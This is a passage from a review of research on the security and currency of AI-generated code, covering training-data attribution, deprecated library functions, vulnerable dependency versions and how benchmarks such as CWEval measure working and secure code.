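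The supply of examples may explain the uneven results. Tran and colleagues point out that the public code contained few vulnerable files for some weaknesses, and that those files did many different things, which makes a common pattern harder to learn. The comparison also has no control model fine-tuned on a similar amount of secure code, so some of the increase could come from the loss of earlier safety training, as in Giordani's explanation.

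Other researchers have deliberately planted faulty examples in training data and got models to reproduce them. This proves that faulty examples can cause faulty output, but not that accidental flaws do. All these experiments use a much higher concentration of bad code than a normal corpus contains. Filtering experiments, which remove vulnerable code instead of adding it, test more closely whether ordinary training data causes insecure output.

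### Tracing output back to the training data

Some tools start from a finished answer and search for its sources. The most ambitious is OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which works with OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. For the largest model it covers, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds per answer.

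The search is fast because the developers indexed the corpus in advance. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other and the software can look them up like a word in a dictionary. Starting from each token of the answer, OLMoTrace looks for the longest passage that appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages with the rarest tokens, about 23 passages for a 458-token answer, and shows up to ten source documents for each.

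A match proves only that the text was in the training data, and Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that it caused the output. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition problem with a calculation that ends in 210. The same calculation appears in its training data, but a model that can do arithmetic would write it anyway.

OLMoTrace is also poorly suited to code. Its matches can't continue past a line break, so it can't show a copied function as one passage. Changing a variable name also breaks a match. The tool by Gurioli and colleagues handles renamed variables better. A small model converts the code into a list of numbers that represents its structure and content, and the tool retrieves the 100 snippets with the most similar lists. It then ranks them by how many short sequences of characters they share with the original code. However, Gurioli and colleagues did not test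 it on code that a model had written.

Influence functions address the causal question more directly. They estimate how an output's loss would change if one training example counted slightly more during training. A lower loss means that the model finds the output more likely. If the extra weight on the example is ε, the change is approximately

ΔL = −ε · g(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example).

Here g is the gradient for each text, and H describes how the gradient of the total training loss changes as the weights change. If the gradients for the example and the output point in similar directions, the result is usually negative, which means the example makes the output more likely.

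The calculation is difficult because H has one row and one column for every weight, so for a model with 32 billion weights it would have about 10²¹ entries. Researchers use approximations, but they also need a gradient for every training example. Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for training sets of trillions of tokens.

*TRAK* (2023) presents an attribution method meant for larger models and tests it on facts. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on a set of short texts, picked out facts that it could state only afterwards, and checked whether the method could find the texts that contained each fact. This test is useful, but a text can contain a fact without being the reason the model learned it. An insecure coding habit is even harder to trace, because thousands of files may each contribute a little.

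| Method | What it requires | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Text match | The training data | The same text is in the corpus |
| Influence estimate | The training data and the model's weights | The example probably made the output more likely |
| Training on changed data | The training data and enough computing power | The changed data, taken together, affects the output |

None of these methods works for outsiders if a company keeps its corpus secret, because a model's weights contain no references to the files it learned from. Hohensinner and colleagues conclude that researchers can connect parts of a model to its sources only when developers disclose both the weights and the data. As a partial substitute, researchers can use a model's probabilities to estimate whether it was trained on a particular file, as the tool CodeMI by He and colleagues does. This doesn't show whether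 the file influenced the model.

Secrecy also makes it hard to explain why a product improves. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated an earlier test on a newer version of Copilot and found that 27% of its suggestions were vulnerable, down from 36%. The share fell by more than half in six scenarios, including one on SQL injection and one on path traversal. GitHub could have changed the training data, the model or a filter on its output, and the test can't separate their effects. StarCoder2 would be a better subject for research on causes, since its weights and training data are public.

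### How much the research adds up to

Ten of the 114 papers that He and colleagues reviewed connect vulnerable training code with insecure output. Some measure how much vulnerable code a corpus contains, some look for known flaws in a model's output, and others change the training data. The ten include Jahanshahi and Mockus's audit of The Stack v2, which did not test any model's output, and a study of Copilot by Asare and colleagues, who could not see its training data.

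Ten papers that agree do not amount to ten confirmations of the same result. He et al. say they treat the links as associations unless a study isolates a cause. They also warn that the number of papers behind a link measures attention to it, not the strength of the effect.

The evidence is better for code that doesn't work than for insecure code. Fourteen papers link incorrect or obsolete training code to incorrect output. In one of them, the researchers trained models with the same design, settings and amount of data, and found that removing code that failed to compile made the output more correct. Such an experiment is easier to run on compilation than on security, because a compiler shows clearly whether each file compiles.

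He and colleagues also found 22 papers on gaps in training data, such as tasks, programming languages or security cases that the data barely covers. A model may write insecure code because it has seen too few safe examples, even if it has seen hardly any vulnerable ones. The training data would still be the cause, but deleting vulnerable files would not solve the problem. Such gaps could explain some missing safeguards, where there may be no vulnerable pattern to delete.

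### Prompts, missing context and rewards

Changing the request can make the same model write safer code. In the encryption test, GPT-3.5 removed the violations in 42 of the 100 cases when the researchers asked for a secure solution, and in another 26 when they pointed out the exact line at fault. In most of the remaining cases, it kept CBC, an encryption mode that the researchers counted as a violation but the model did not. The model's weights were the same throughout, so in most cases it could already write a safer answer when it gave the insecure one.

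Jesse and colleagues got a similar result without mentioning bugs or security. They used a separate program to write a short comment describing what the next lines should do, and placed the comment above those lines. With the comment, Codex wrote more than twice as many fixes, and the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.96 to 1.03. Part of the improvement probably came from information in the comment, because the program had written it from the corrected code. When the comment described the buggy code instead, the ratio still fell to 1.56 for Codex, but it rose for most of the smaller models.

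The prompt doesn't always have this much influence. In the test with 200 vulnerable functions, repaired code in the prompt didn't help. The prompt and the training data can also both contribute to insecure output, since the training data shapes which versions a model can write and how likely each is in a given context, and the prompt supplies that context.

Missing context could also explain insecure output, and this explanation depends less on the training data. Asare and colleagues acknowledge that Copilot was given only the part of a single file that came before the flaw. The original programmer may have known the whole project. A function can safely use a file name without checking it if another function has already done so. Without the rest of the project, a model has to guess whether the check is needed, and code that leaves it out often works. This may be one reason Copilot did so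 badly on input validation, though the study did not test this.

Training after pretraining could also favour insecure code, since functional tests often reward it as much as safe code. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model rewarded only for code quality learned to write trivial programs that did not work. Rewarding only working code could plausibly make models neglect security in a similar way. Testing this would require training copies of one pretrained model on the same tasks, with and without a reward for security, so that any difference in their output could not come from the pretraining data.

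## Deprecated functions and vulnerable library versions in generated code

Outdated code is easier to trace to training data than insecure code, because the old function and its replacement have known names and release notes date the change. PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning, has a function that solves least-squares problems, such as finding the line that best fits a set of points. Its developers have renamed the function twice:

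```python
torch.gels(b, A)          # deprecated in version 1.2, August 2019
torch.lstsq(b, A)         # deprecated in version 1.9, June 2021
torch.linalg.lstsq(A, b)  # current
```

A model could write an injectable SQL query without having seen one, but the name `torch.gels` almost certainly comes from the training data or the prompt, although the name alone doesn't show which file it came from. He et al. illustrate this kind of carryover with `urllib2`, a module for web requests that exists only in Python 2.

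Finding old functions also takes less judgement than finding weaknesses, because nobody has to decide whether an attacker could exploit the call. But repairing the call can require more than changing the function's name. For example, the last change to the least-squares function also reversed the order of its two inputs.

### How often models choose the old function

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, were the first to measure how often code models use deprecated functions. They used the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas, TensorFlow and PyTorch, to list deprecated functions and their recommended replacements. They then searched public repositories for code that called either the deprecated function or its replacement. This gave them 145 pairs of functions, with 9,022 passages of code that called the deprecated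 function and 19,103 that called the replacement.

For each passage, the researchers removed the line with the call and everything after it, then asked seven models to write the next line. They sorted the answers to these 28,125 prompts into those that used the old function, those that used the new one, and all others. The deprecated usage rate leaves out the others:

DUR = D / (D + R),

where D is the number of completions that use the deprecated function and R is the number that use its replacement.

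| Model | Used either function | DUR, all prompts | DUR after old code | DUR after new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 11.0% | 24.9% | 77.7% | 9.0% |
| CodeGen 2B | 18.8% | 32.6% | 89.6% | 11.3% |
| CodeGen 6B | 22.7% | 34.2% | 90.0% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 11.0% | 27.2% | 69.7% | 11.6% |
| StarCoder2 3B | 9.3% | 34.4% | 79.4% | 17.0% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 23.4% | 34.2% | 86.9% | 12.1% |
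| GPT-3.5 | 13.2% | 37.4% | 85.7% | 17.8% |

Overall, between 25% and 38% of the completions that used either the deprecated function or its replacement called the deprecated one. GPT-3.5 used one of the two functions in only 13.2% of its completions, so about 5% of all its completions called the deprecated one. Completions that used neither function were not necessarily wrong, because many tasks have several solutions.

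The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from old code. With equal numbers of old and new prompts, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49%. The last column is a better guide for someone starting a new project, and there the models still chose the deprecated function in 9% to 18% of the cases counted.

### The influence of the surrounding code

Wang and colleagues tested two ways to repair such completions. They also compared the probabilities that the six models with public weights gave to the old and new names. They put each name after the prompt and added the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, as in the training loss. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a name whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a total probability of 0.36.

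In all six models, the old name was on average more likely after old code, and the new name was more likely after new code. The differences were far too large to be due to chance. If a model favoured whichever name was more common in its training data, the same name would be more likely after both old and new code. The result fits the earlier explanation that models learn different frequencies for different contexts.

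As in the Copilot test, the prompts come from public projects, so the models may have memorised some of the files. Wang and colleagues also did not vary how often each name appeared in the training data. Frequency may still determine which name a model generates when the surrounding code does not indicate which one to use.

They suggest that models make more mistakes when old and new code look alike, as when a developer moves a function without changing how people use it. To test this, they measured how many variable and function names the passages of old and new code shared. Transformers, a library for running language models, had 67% overlap and deprecated usage rates of 40% to 100%. NumPy had 6% overlap and rates below 20%. The pattern is loose, though, because Seaborn, a library for drawing charts, had the lowest overlap, at 5%, but rates of 20% to 60%. The Transformers result also comes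 from only 163 prompts.

### Where newer models stand

All seven models date from early 2024 or earlier, and the largest with public weights had seven billion parameters. Later tests usually specify a library version and require code that works with it. Writing code for a specific version is harder than avoiding deprecated functions, because an old project may need a function that has since been deprecated.

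For *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) wrote 328 problems of this kind, covering 26 Python libraries, and ran each model's answer with the stated version installed. The best models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48% to 51% of the problems on the first attempt. On a problem that required a chart made with seaborn 0.13.0, GPT-4o mini used the setting `bw`, which seaborn's developers had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

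Not all the failures involve outdated code, since ordinary mistakes can also make a program fail its tests. When the researchers gave the models the error from a failed test and let them try again, many could correct their code, and the commercial models' scores rose to between 60% and 70%.

*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Some questions ask for a missing call in real code from a project that specifies its library version. Others ask for a function's name from a description, or for its full list of parameters. The researchers separated stable functions, which were the same in every version covered, from evolving ones, which developers had added, removed or changed.

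| Model | Score on stable functions | Score on evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 |

The gap between the two scores was about 13 points for GPT-4.1, released in 2025, and about 6 points for GPT-5.5, released a year later.

Few of the remaining errors were calls to functions from the wrong version. When GPT-5.5 filled in calls to evolving functions, it chose a function missing from the project's version in 0% to 1.1% of cases, depending on the library. It more often chose the wrong function from the right version. Newer models therefore seem to rarely call removed functions, but these figures are not comparable with the deprecated usage rate. Wang and colleagues counted an old function as deprecated even in an old project, while Cipollone and colleagues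 counted it as correct if the project's version still had it.

Errors were more common with parameters. For functions whose parameters had changed, about 4% to 6% of the parameters GPT-5.5 listed belonged to a different version of the function.

Adding the version number to the prompt barely improved the choice of function. In a separate PyTorch test, it raised scores on evolving functions by 1.7 to 2.8 points when three models could reason before answering, and by less when they could not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web search tool in one test but never used it in 16,444 tasks. Since most of the tests excluded reasoning and tools, they don't show how often a coding agent that reads documentation and runs its code would make the same mistakes.

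Comparing names also misses functions that keep their name but change their behaviour. The VersionExec test in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) covers such cases by running programs with both an old and a new version of the library. The programming language Rust has a new release about every six weeks. *RustEvo²* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 588 changes to Rust and its libraries, also by running code. The models succeeded on 38.0% of tasks about changed behaviour, compared with 65.8% of tasks about functions that Rust's developers had newly approved for general use.

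### Library versions with known vulnerabilities

A program that calls only current functions can still depend on a vulnerable library version, as in the Log4j example. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a Python example in which a model wrote a working program that used the encryption library `cryptography` and noted version 41.0.3 beside the import. That version has seven known CVEs, but it installs normally, so the user sees no warning.

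To measure how common this is, the team gave ten models 1,000 Python questions posted on Stack Overflow between 2020 and 2025. One prompt asked for a version number in a comment beside each imported library, and another asked for a separate requirements file. The team then checked the versions against a database of known vulnerabilities as it stood in February 2026.

| Model | Libraries given a version in comments | Answers with a known CVE | Libraries given a version in the file | Answers with a known CVE |
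|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 46.2% | 6.5% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 50.7% | 8.5% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.3% | 54.0% | 51.3% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.9% | 55.7% | 45.9% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 26.8% | 36.7% | 59.2% | 44.3% |

Across all ten models, 37% to 56% of the answers with version comments included a library version with a known CVE. These shares do not apply to Python libraries in general, because the researchers chose questions about libraries that had at least one CVE on record. A CVE endangers a program only if the program uses the faulty part of the library, and the study did not check whether the generated code did.

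Between 63% and 75% of the vulnerable versions were rated high or critical in severity, compared with 29% of all vulnerability records for Python libraries in the database. The researchers' comparison probably exaggerates the difference because it sets library versions against individual vulnerabilities, and a version with seven CVEs has seven chances to include a severe one.

The totals also include versions that no model chose, because the researchers counted the latest release as of February 2026 whenever a model gave no version. This probably explains why they report 400 uses of Django 6.0.1, a January 2026 release of the web framework, across all ten models. They also report that GPT-5.4 named no version newer than its training data, which ends in August 2025, so it can't have chosen that release.

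When GPT-5.4 specified versions for almost every library, 46% of its answers had a known CVE. In requirements files, it specified so few versions that nearly all the libraries counted were the latest releases, and the share was still 28%. Its own preference for older versions may therefore account for roughly 18 of those 46 percentage points.

The models often gave the same old version of a library. When they specified a version of `requests`, a library for web requests with more than 50 releases, it was 2.31.0 in 75% of cases. When they specified a version of NumPy, it was 1.24.3 in 43% of cases. This overlap between models from different companies suggests a shared source, most likely public code and documentation. Alternatively, some developers may have trained their models on text from other models.

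About 11% of the versions in comments did not match any published release, and the models shared some of these mistakes. Several gave version 4.8.0 of the image library `opencv-python`, whose real version numbers have a fourth part, as in 4.8.0.74. A model can therefore produce a plausible version number without copying a complete, valid one.

Old library versions can also stop a program from running. Some older releases need `distutils`, a module that Python's developers removed in version 3.12. In a separate set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and passed an automated check on Python 3.10, but only 34% did on Python 3.12. Users who see an installation error know to look for another version, but they get no such warning with `cryptography` 41.0.3.

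Asking the models to avoid versions with known CVEs lowered the share of affected answers by at most 2.2 percentage points, and raised it by 4.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers supplied a list of recommended versions, the share fell to between 11% and 28%. The models could mostly use a safer version when given its number, but rarely chose one themselves. Similarly, the coding agents in *YUL* (2026) gave few outdated versions when they used package-manager commands that fetch the latest release.

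### Training cutoffs and the frequency of old code

A model may use an old function because its replacement was released after the training cutoff, the date when data collection ended. Filtering the data cannot add examples from after that date. In other cases, the training data contains the replacement, but the old function appears more often.

Suppose programmers publish 1,000 calls to a function every year, and its developers rename it after eight years. Even if everyone switches immediately, a corpus collected two years later will have 8,000 calls that use the old name and 2,000 that use the new one. Deleting 6,000 old calls would make the numbers equal. If the corpus were collected just before the change, it would have no new calls, and deleting old ones would not fix that.

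Cutoffs seem to matter. In the Rust tests, models succeeded on 56.1% of tasks about changes made before their cutoff and 32.5% of tasks about later changes. The two groups contain different functions, so part of the difference could be because the later changes were harder.

Liang and colleagues also give an example where the new function predates the model's training cutoff. Rust's developers approved `first_chunk_mut`, a safer way to access the start of a list, for general use in March 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data ran to April 2024, still wrote the older and less safe code, but used the new function when the prompt described it. The function was approved only about a month before the cutoff, so little public code can have used it by then, although Liang and colleagues say it was available well before the cutoff.

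Cipollone and colleagues provide better evidence that a recent cutoff is not enough. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all have cutoffs later than every library version tested, but their scores on evolving functions still fell further behind their scores on stable functions with newer versions. For models whose cutoffs fell within the range of versions, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points across the releases before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it.

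The stable functions come from the same releases, which makes them a useful control, and their scores stayed almost flat. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the decline depends on how much code for each version existed at the time of training. This is plausible, but they inferred it from release dates and did not count the code in any training corpus.

The library versions that models choose follow a similar pattern. For each of the ten models, the typical version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's training cutoff. The median release date was July 2023 for the versions Kimi K2.5 chose and June 2023 for those Qwen3.5 397B chose. Qwen's choices were no newer even though its recorded cutoff was January 2026, almost two years after Kimi's in April 2024. However, Chengjie Wang and colleagues got these two cutoffs by asking the models, which is unreliable.

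The age of the questions may also have led to older library versions, since about three quarters of the Stack Overflow questions dated from 2020 to 2022. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the typical version was newer than most of the questions.

Developers have to supply information about functions released after the training cutoff, either by adding it to the prompt or by changing the model's weights. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the first approach in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, using 270 changes to Python libraries and 11 mostly older models, including CodeLlama and GPT-4o mini. With a short description of the change, the models tried to apply it about 75% of the time, and 43% of those attempts ran. With full documentation, 66% of attempts ran. When a model did not apply the change, it used the old function in 16% of cases and more often left out the required function.

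A late cutoff doesn't stop models from requesting vulnerable library versions either. Across the ten models, 72% to 91% of the CVEs in the library versions counted were public before the model's cutoff. A model may not connect the files that request those versions with vulnerability notices published elsewhere. Corpus builders could label or remove requests for versions already known to be vulnerable. For CVEs published after the cutoff, someone has to check the version against a current database when the model writes the code or the user installs the library.

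## How secure generated code is today, and how that is measured

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot programming tasks in which a serious weakness was likely. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable, as Kadam (2026) recounts in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of techniques for improving generated code. That figure, which researchers still quote, describes an early product on deliberately risky tasks. The best current models write code that works and passes security tests about three times in four on short functions, and about one time in four on hard tasks in real projects.

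### Why static benchmarks mislead

Early security benchmarks relied on static analysis, which misses many weaknesses. SecurityEval has 130 tasks, each meant to provoke a particular weakness. Its creators found the intended weakness in 18.46% of Copilot's answers when they used the static analysis tool CodeQL, and in 73.84% when they read the answers themselves (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*). These percentages correspond to 24 and 96 answers, so CodeQL missed at least three quarters of the cases found by reading.

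Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEval*, give an example that involves redirecting visitors to an address they supply. A careless programmer might check the address like this:

```python
if "example.com" in url:
    return redirect(url)
```

This also accepts `https://attacker.net/?x=example.com`. CodeQL's rule looks for a few insecure ways to check an address, including `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. It caught two insecure versions of the code, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a secure one.

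Static analysis tools also work poorly on incomplete programs. According to Peng and colleagues, CyberSecEval's own detector flags only 562 of its 1,916 samples of vulnerable code, because many of the samples have syntax errors or missing libraries.

In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) looked for 12 weaknesses in Python programs from seven AI tools. Their CodeQL queries found no cases of six of the weaknesses, including SQL injection, but the queries did not cover three of those six. They then asked GPT-4o, one of the seven tools being tested, to search for all six.

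A benchmark that checks only security has another fault, which is that it rewards code that does nothing:

```python
def save_upload(file, folder):
    return None
```

A function that never writes a file can't write one outside its folder, so it can count as secure even if it was supposed to write one. Some researchers therefore also measured functionality, but on separate tasks, mostly algorithm puzzles that involve no files, passwords or untrusted input. A model can score well on both security and functionality by solving the puzzles and avoiding security-sensitive work.

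Peng and colleagues suspect that this happened with one fine-tuned model, which had looked safer and no less capable when security and coding ability were tested on separate benchmarks. On tasks that tested both together, fine-tuning reduced the share of programs that worked from 31% to 15%, and the share that were both working and secure from 14% to 7%. Kadam likewise found that security techniques reduce static-analysis warnings far more often than they increase the share of code that is both working and secure.

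### How CWEval tests a program

CWEval has 119 tasks in Python, JavaScript, C, C++ and Go, covering 31 types of weakness. Each task gives the model the start of a file, with a function's name and inputs, a description of what it should do, and the libraries it may use. The descriptions never mention security, because many users don't mention it either.

Two sets of tests then run on the same program. The functional tests compare its output with the expected output. The security tests attack it and check, for example, whether it exceeds a time limit, reads memory it should not, or lets an attacker change data. The program can use any defence that works, because the tests don't depend on recognising a pattern in the code.

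Peng and colleagues also wrote at least two solutions for each task, including a secure one that passes every test and an insecure one that passes the functional tests but fails a security test. These solutions confirm that the task can be solved securely and that the functional tests alone would not reveal the flaw.

To score a model, researchers have it write n programs for each task. If p of them pass the functional tests and b pass both sets, the scores for one task are:

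func@k = 1 − C(n − p, k) / C(n, k)

func-sec@k = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n. Each fraction is the chance that k randomly chosen programs all fail, so each score is the chance that at least one passes. Researchers average the scores over all tasks. The functionality-security gap and the conditional vulnerability rate (CVR) follow from the same counts:

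gap(k) = func@k − func-sec@k

CVR = (p − b) / p

Suppose a model writes 100 programs for a task, of which 90 work and 70 are both working and secure.

| Measure | One attempt | Ten attempts | Fifty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| func@k | 90% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| func-sec@k | 70% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Gap | 20 points | Almost 0 | 0 |

The CVR, the share of working programs that are insecure, is 20/90, or 22%. With ten attempts, the chance of getting no program that both works and is secure is less than one in 500,000. With fifty it is zero, because only 30 of the 100 programs don't work or are insecure. But someone has to find a secure program among the fifty. A developer who accepts the first answer has a 20% chance of getting code that works but is insecure, so the single-attempt gap better reflects ordinary use.

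### How the gap has changed

Santos de Moura and colleagues applied CWEval to 32 models from seven companies. They tested three successive versions from each company, plus smaller, cheaper models where these existed. Each model generated 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800.

| Company | First and newest main model | Change in single-attempt gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 points |
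| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3, V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax M2.1, M3 | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 235B, Qwen 3.5 397B | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5, GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | −2.7 |

Google's change is small enough to be due to chance. Among the newest main models, the gap, which is the share of all programs that worked but were insecure, ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

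The gap alone understates Google's progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote working code 69% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94% of the time, so the newer model had more working programs that could be insecure. The share of working programs that were insecure fell from about 45% to 30%.

Newer models do not always have a narrower gap. GPT-5's was slightly narrower than that of its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Smaller models were usually not clearly worse than the main ones, but in eight of the nine comparisons with a clear difference, the smaller model had the wider gap. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose single-attempt gap was narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

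Kadam tested still newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The closed models produced code that was both working and secure on 73% to 75% of single attempts at CWEval tasks. Some of the improvement may come from training on those tasks, which have been public since early 2025.

### Are newer models safer?

*Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, 2026) used the same 119 tasks to test four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama. It reached the gloomier conclusion that the gap had narrowed only marginally for GPT and Claude and not at all for Llama, the only one of the three families with public weights.

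Their own figures for GPT and Claude show more improvement than "marginal" suggests. They base that word on a change of about 5 points, roughly the improvement from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o. By GPT-5.2, GPT's single-attempt gap had narrowed by 21.6 points, from 0.360 to 0.144, which is close to what Santos de Moura and colleagues found for OpenAI. Claude's gap narrowed by 12.9 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

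The studies' findings differ on models with public weights. In the larger study, the gap narrowed for all five such families, and about as consistently for DeepSeek as for OpenAI. Llama therefore seems unrepresentative of other models with public weights.

The two teams also measured differently. Cannavale and colleagues had each model write only ten programs per task, and their main score counts a task as solved securely if at least one of the ten is secure. On this measure, the newest GPT, Claude and Llama models had gaps of 10, 17.7 and 25.2 points, which are not comparable with the single-attempt gaps above. Cannavale and colleagues also switched off GPT-5.2's ability to reason before answering, while Santos de Moura and colleagues let GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 reason.

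### Weaknesses that persist or return

Both teams found that almost every model fails at log injection (CWE-117). A typical program writes a user's message straight into a log:

```python
log.write(f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}\n")
```

If a logged message contains a line break followed by `[2026-12-01 09:00] Received: payment approved`, the log will include an entry for an event that never happened. HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) is a similar mistake in the headers that a web server sends before a page. A line break there lets an attacker add headers or replace the page.

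For both weaknesses, nearly all working programs were vulnerable, regardless of which company made the model. The main exception was GPT-5, which avoided response splitting in more than half of its working programs, though GPT-5.6 Sol kept only part of that improvement. The fix only requires removing line breaks from the input, so the failures aren't due to the difficulty of the code. A programmer might also expect another part of the project to clean the input first, which a test of one function can't take into account.

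Other weaknesses vary by model. In these tests, cross-site scripting was frequent in code from OpenAI's earlier main models and absent from that of its newer ones, while every working program from Qwen's models still had the flaw. Path traversal, which the 2025 test found in 76 of 80 file servers written by chatbots, still affected at least half of the working programs from each of the newest models except GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

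Some weaknesses have come back. In one task, a user supplies a text and a search term. Earlier models wrote a plain text search, but the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek write code that treats the term as a regular expression, a pattern written in a small language for describing text. This gives the program more features but makes it easier to attack. Some patterns, such as `(a+)+$`, can take an enormous time to check against a suitable text, so an attacker who controls both can stall the server.

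Both teams also found that newer models wrote code that reads past the end of a block of memory (CWE-125), a mistake that GPT-4o never made in these tests. Cannavale and colleagues attribute it to more elaborate low-level code in C and C++. But CWEval has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so a jump from 0% to 100% can result from a model approaching a single problem differently.

### From functions to whole projects

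A ten-line function leaves out much of what makes real software hard to secure. BaxBench tests models on writing complete server applications, with 28 scenarios in each of 14 programming frameworks, and runs attacks against the finished programs. When it was released, attacks succeeded against around half of the working programs. SusVibes takes 186 tasks from Python projects whose maintainers had fixed a real vulnerability, and has an agent reimplement the affected feature. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* uses 150 vulnerabilities in seven languages and turns each into three tasks: filling in a function, writing a file, and rebuilding a larger part of the project.

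| Benchmark | Models | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Closed models tested by Kadam | 73–75% |
| BaxBench | Closed models tested by Kadam | 56–59% |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in three coding tools | 20–24% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Six agents, including Claude Fable 5 | 16–25% |

The agents in the last row wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, so most of their failures were in security. Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined score, at 25.1%. No agent solved more than 12% of the vulnerability scenarios securely in all three forms.

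These low scores probably have more to do with which tasks were chosen than with how large the tasks were. Within the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, a larger task made working code less likely but did not make the code less secure. The selection favoured vulnerabilities in large projects whose repairs covered many files and lines, and every task contains a pitfall that led a real programmer to write vulnerable code. The 25% is therefore not an estimate of the share of everyday generated code that is secure.

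The coding tool a model runs in also affects the result. The security company Endor Labs ran GPT-5.5 on SusVibes in two tools in the same week. With Cursor, 87.2% of solutions worked and 23.5% both worked and were secure. With OpenAI's Codex, the figures were 61.5% and 20.1%. Cursor produced more secure solutions even though its gap between the two figures was wider, at 64 points against 41, so a narrower gap can mean that less of the code works.

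*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes similar results from Ilya Kabanov's tests on SusVibes and CyberSecEval. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, wrote correct code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of their answers were both correct and secure. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding security flaws, paid for the tests but says it had no influence on the design or conclusions.

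Security tests can contain errors too. In one SusVibes task, the scoring program allowed up to three failed tests. Endor Labs found that it marked an agent's solution secure even though the solution had failed two tests, one of which was the security test. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* reports that some of the tests it inherited checked the source text, so a solution could sometimes pass by including certain comments. After the tests were rewritten, a check confirmed that vulnerable code still failed when the repair was pasted in as comments.

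AutoBaxBench, a related benchmark, can undercount individual weaknesses because each of its attack programs looks for several but reports only the first it finds. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes splitting these programs so that each reports one weakness, and applying the same set of disguised paths to every path traversal task, since a server may block `../` but still accept an encoded form of it.

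### Models take the path that a library or prompt offers

The same weakness can be common in one programming language and rare in another. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared the weaknesses that CWEval tests in all five languages and found the largest difference in code that checks JSON Web Tokens, signed pieces of text that websites use to recognise a logged-in user. Across all 32 models, 73% of working programs in Go and 71% in C had the weakness, compared with 4% in Python.

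The insecure programs checked the signature but did not fix which algorithm the token had to use. Python's library refuses to decode a token unless the programmer names an algorithm:

```python
jwt.decode(token, key, algorithms=["HS256"])
```

Almost every Python program therefore named one. The 73% overstates the practical danger, though. The insecure programs accepted only algorithms that use the same secret key, so an attacker without the key still couldn't forge a signature. But the comparison shows that a required argument can lead models to write a safer call without any mention of security.

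In a task about YAML, a text format for settings and other data, Python did much worse than JavaScript. The two ways to read a YAML file in Python look almost the same:

```python
yaml.load(text, Loader=Loader)  # can run commands hidden in the text
yaml.safe_load(text)            # reads only plain data
```

In Python, 80% of working programs were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript. The usual JavaScript function is safe by default, whereas the Python prompt already imported the unsafe `Loader`, which most programs used. About one in five called `safe_load` instead, and all of those were secure. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of what models would write if the prompt did not import `Loader`.

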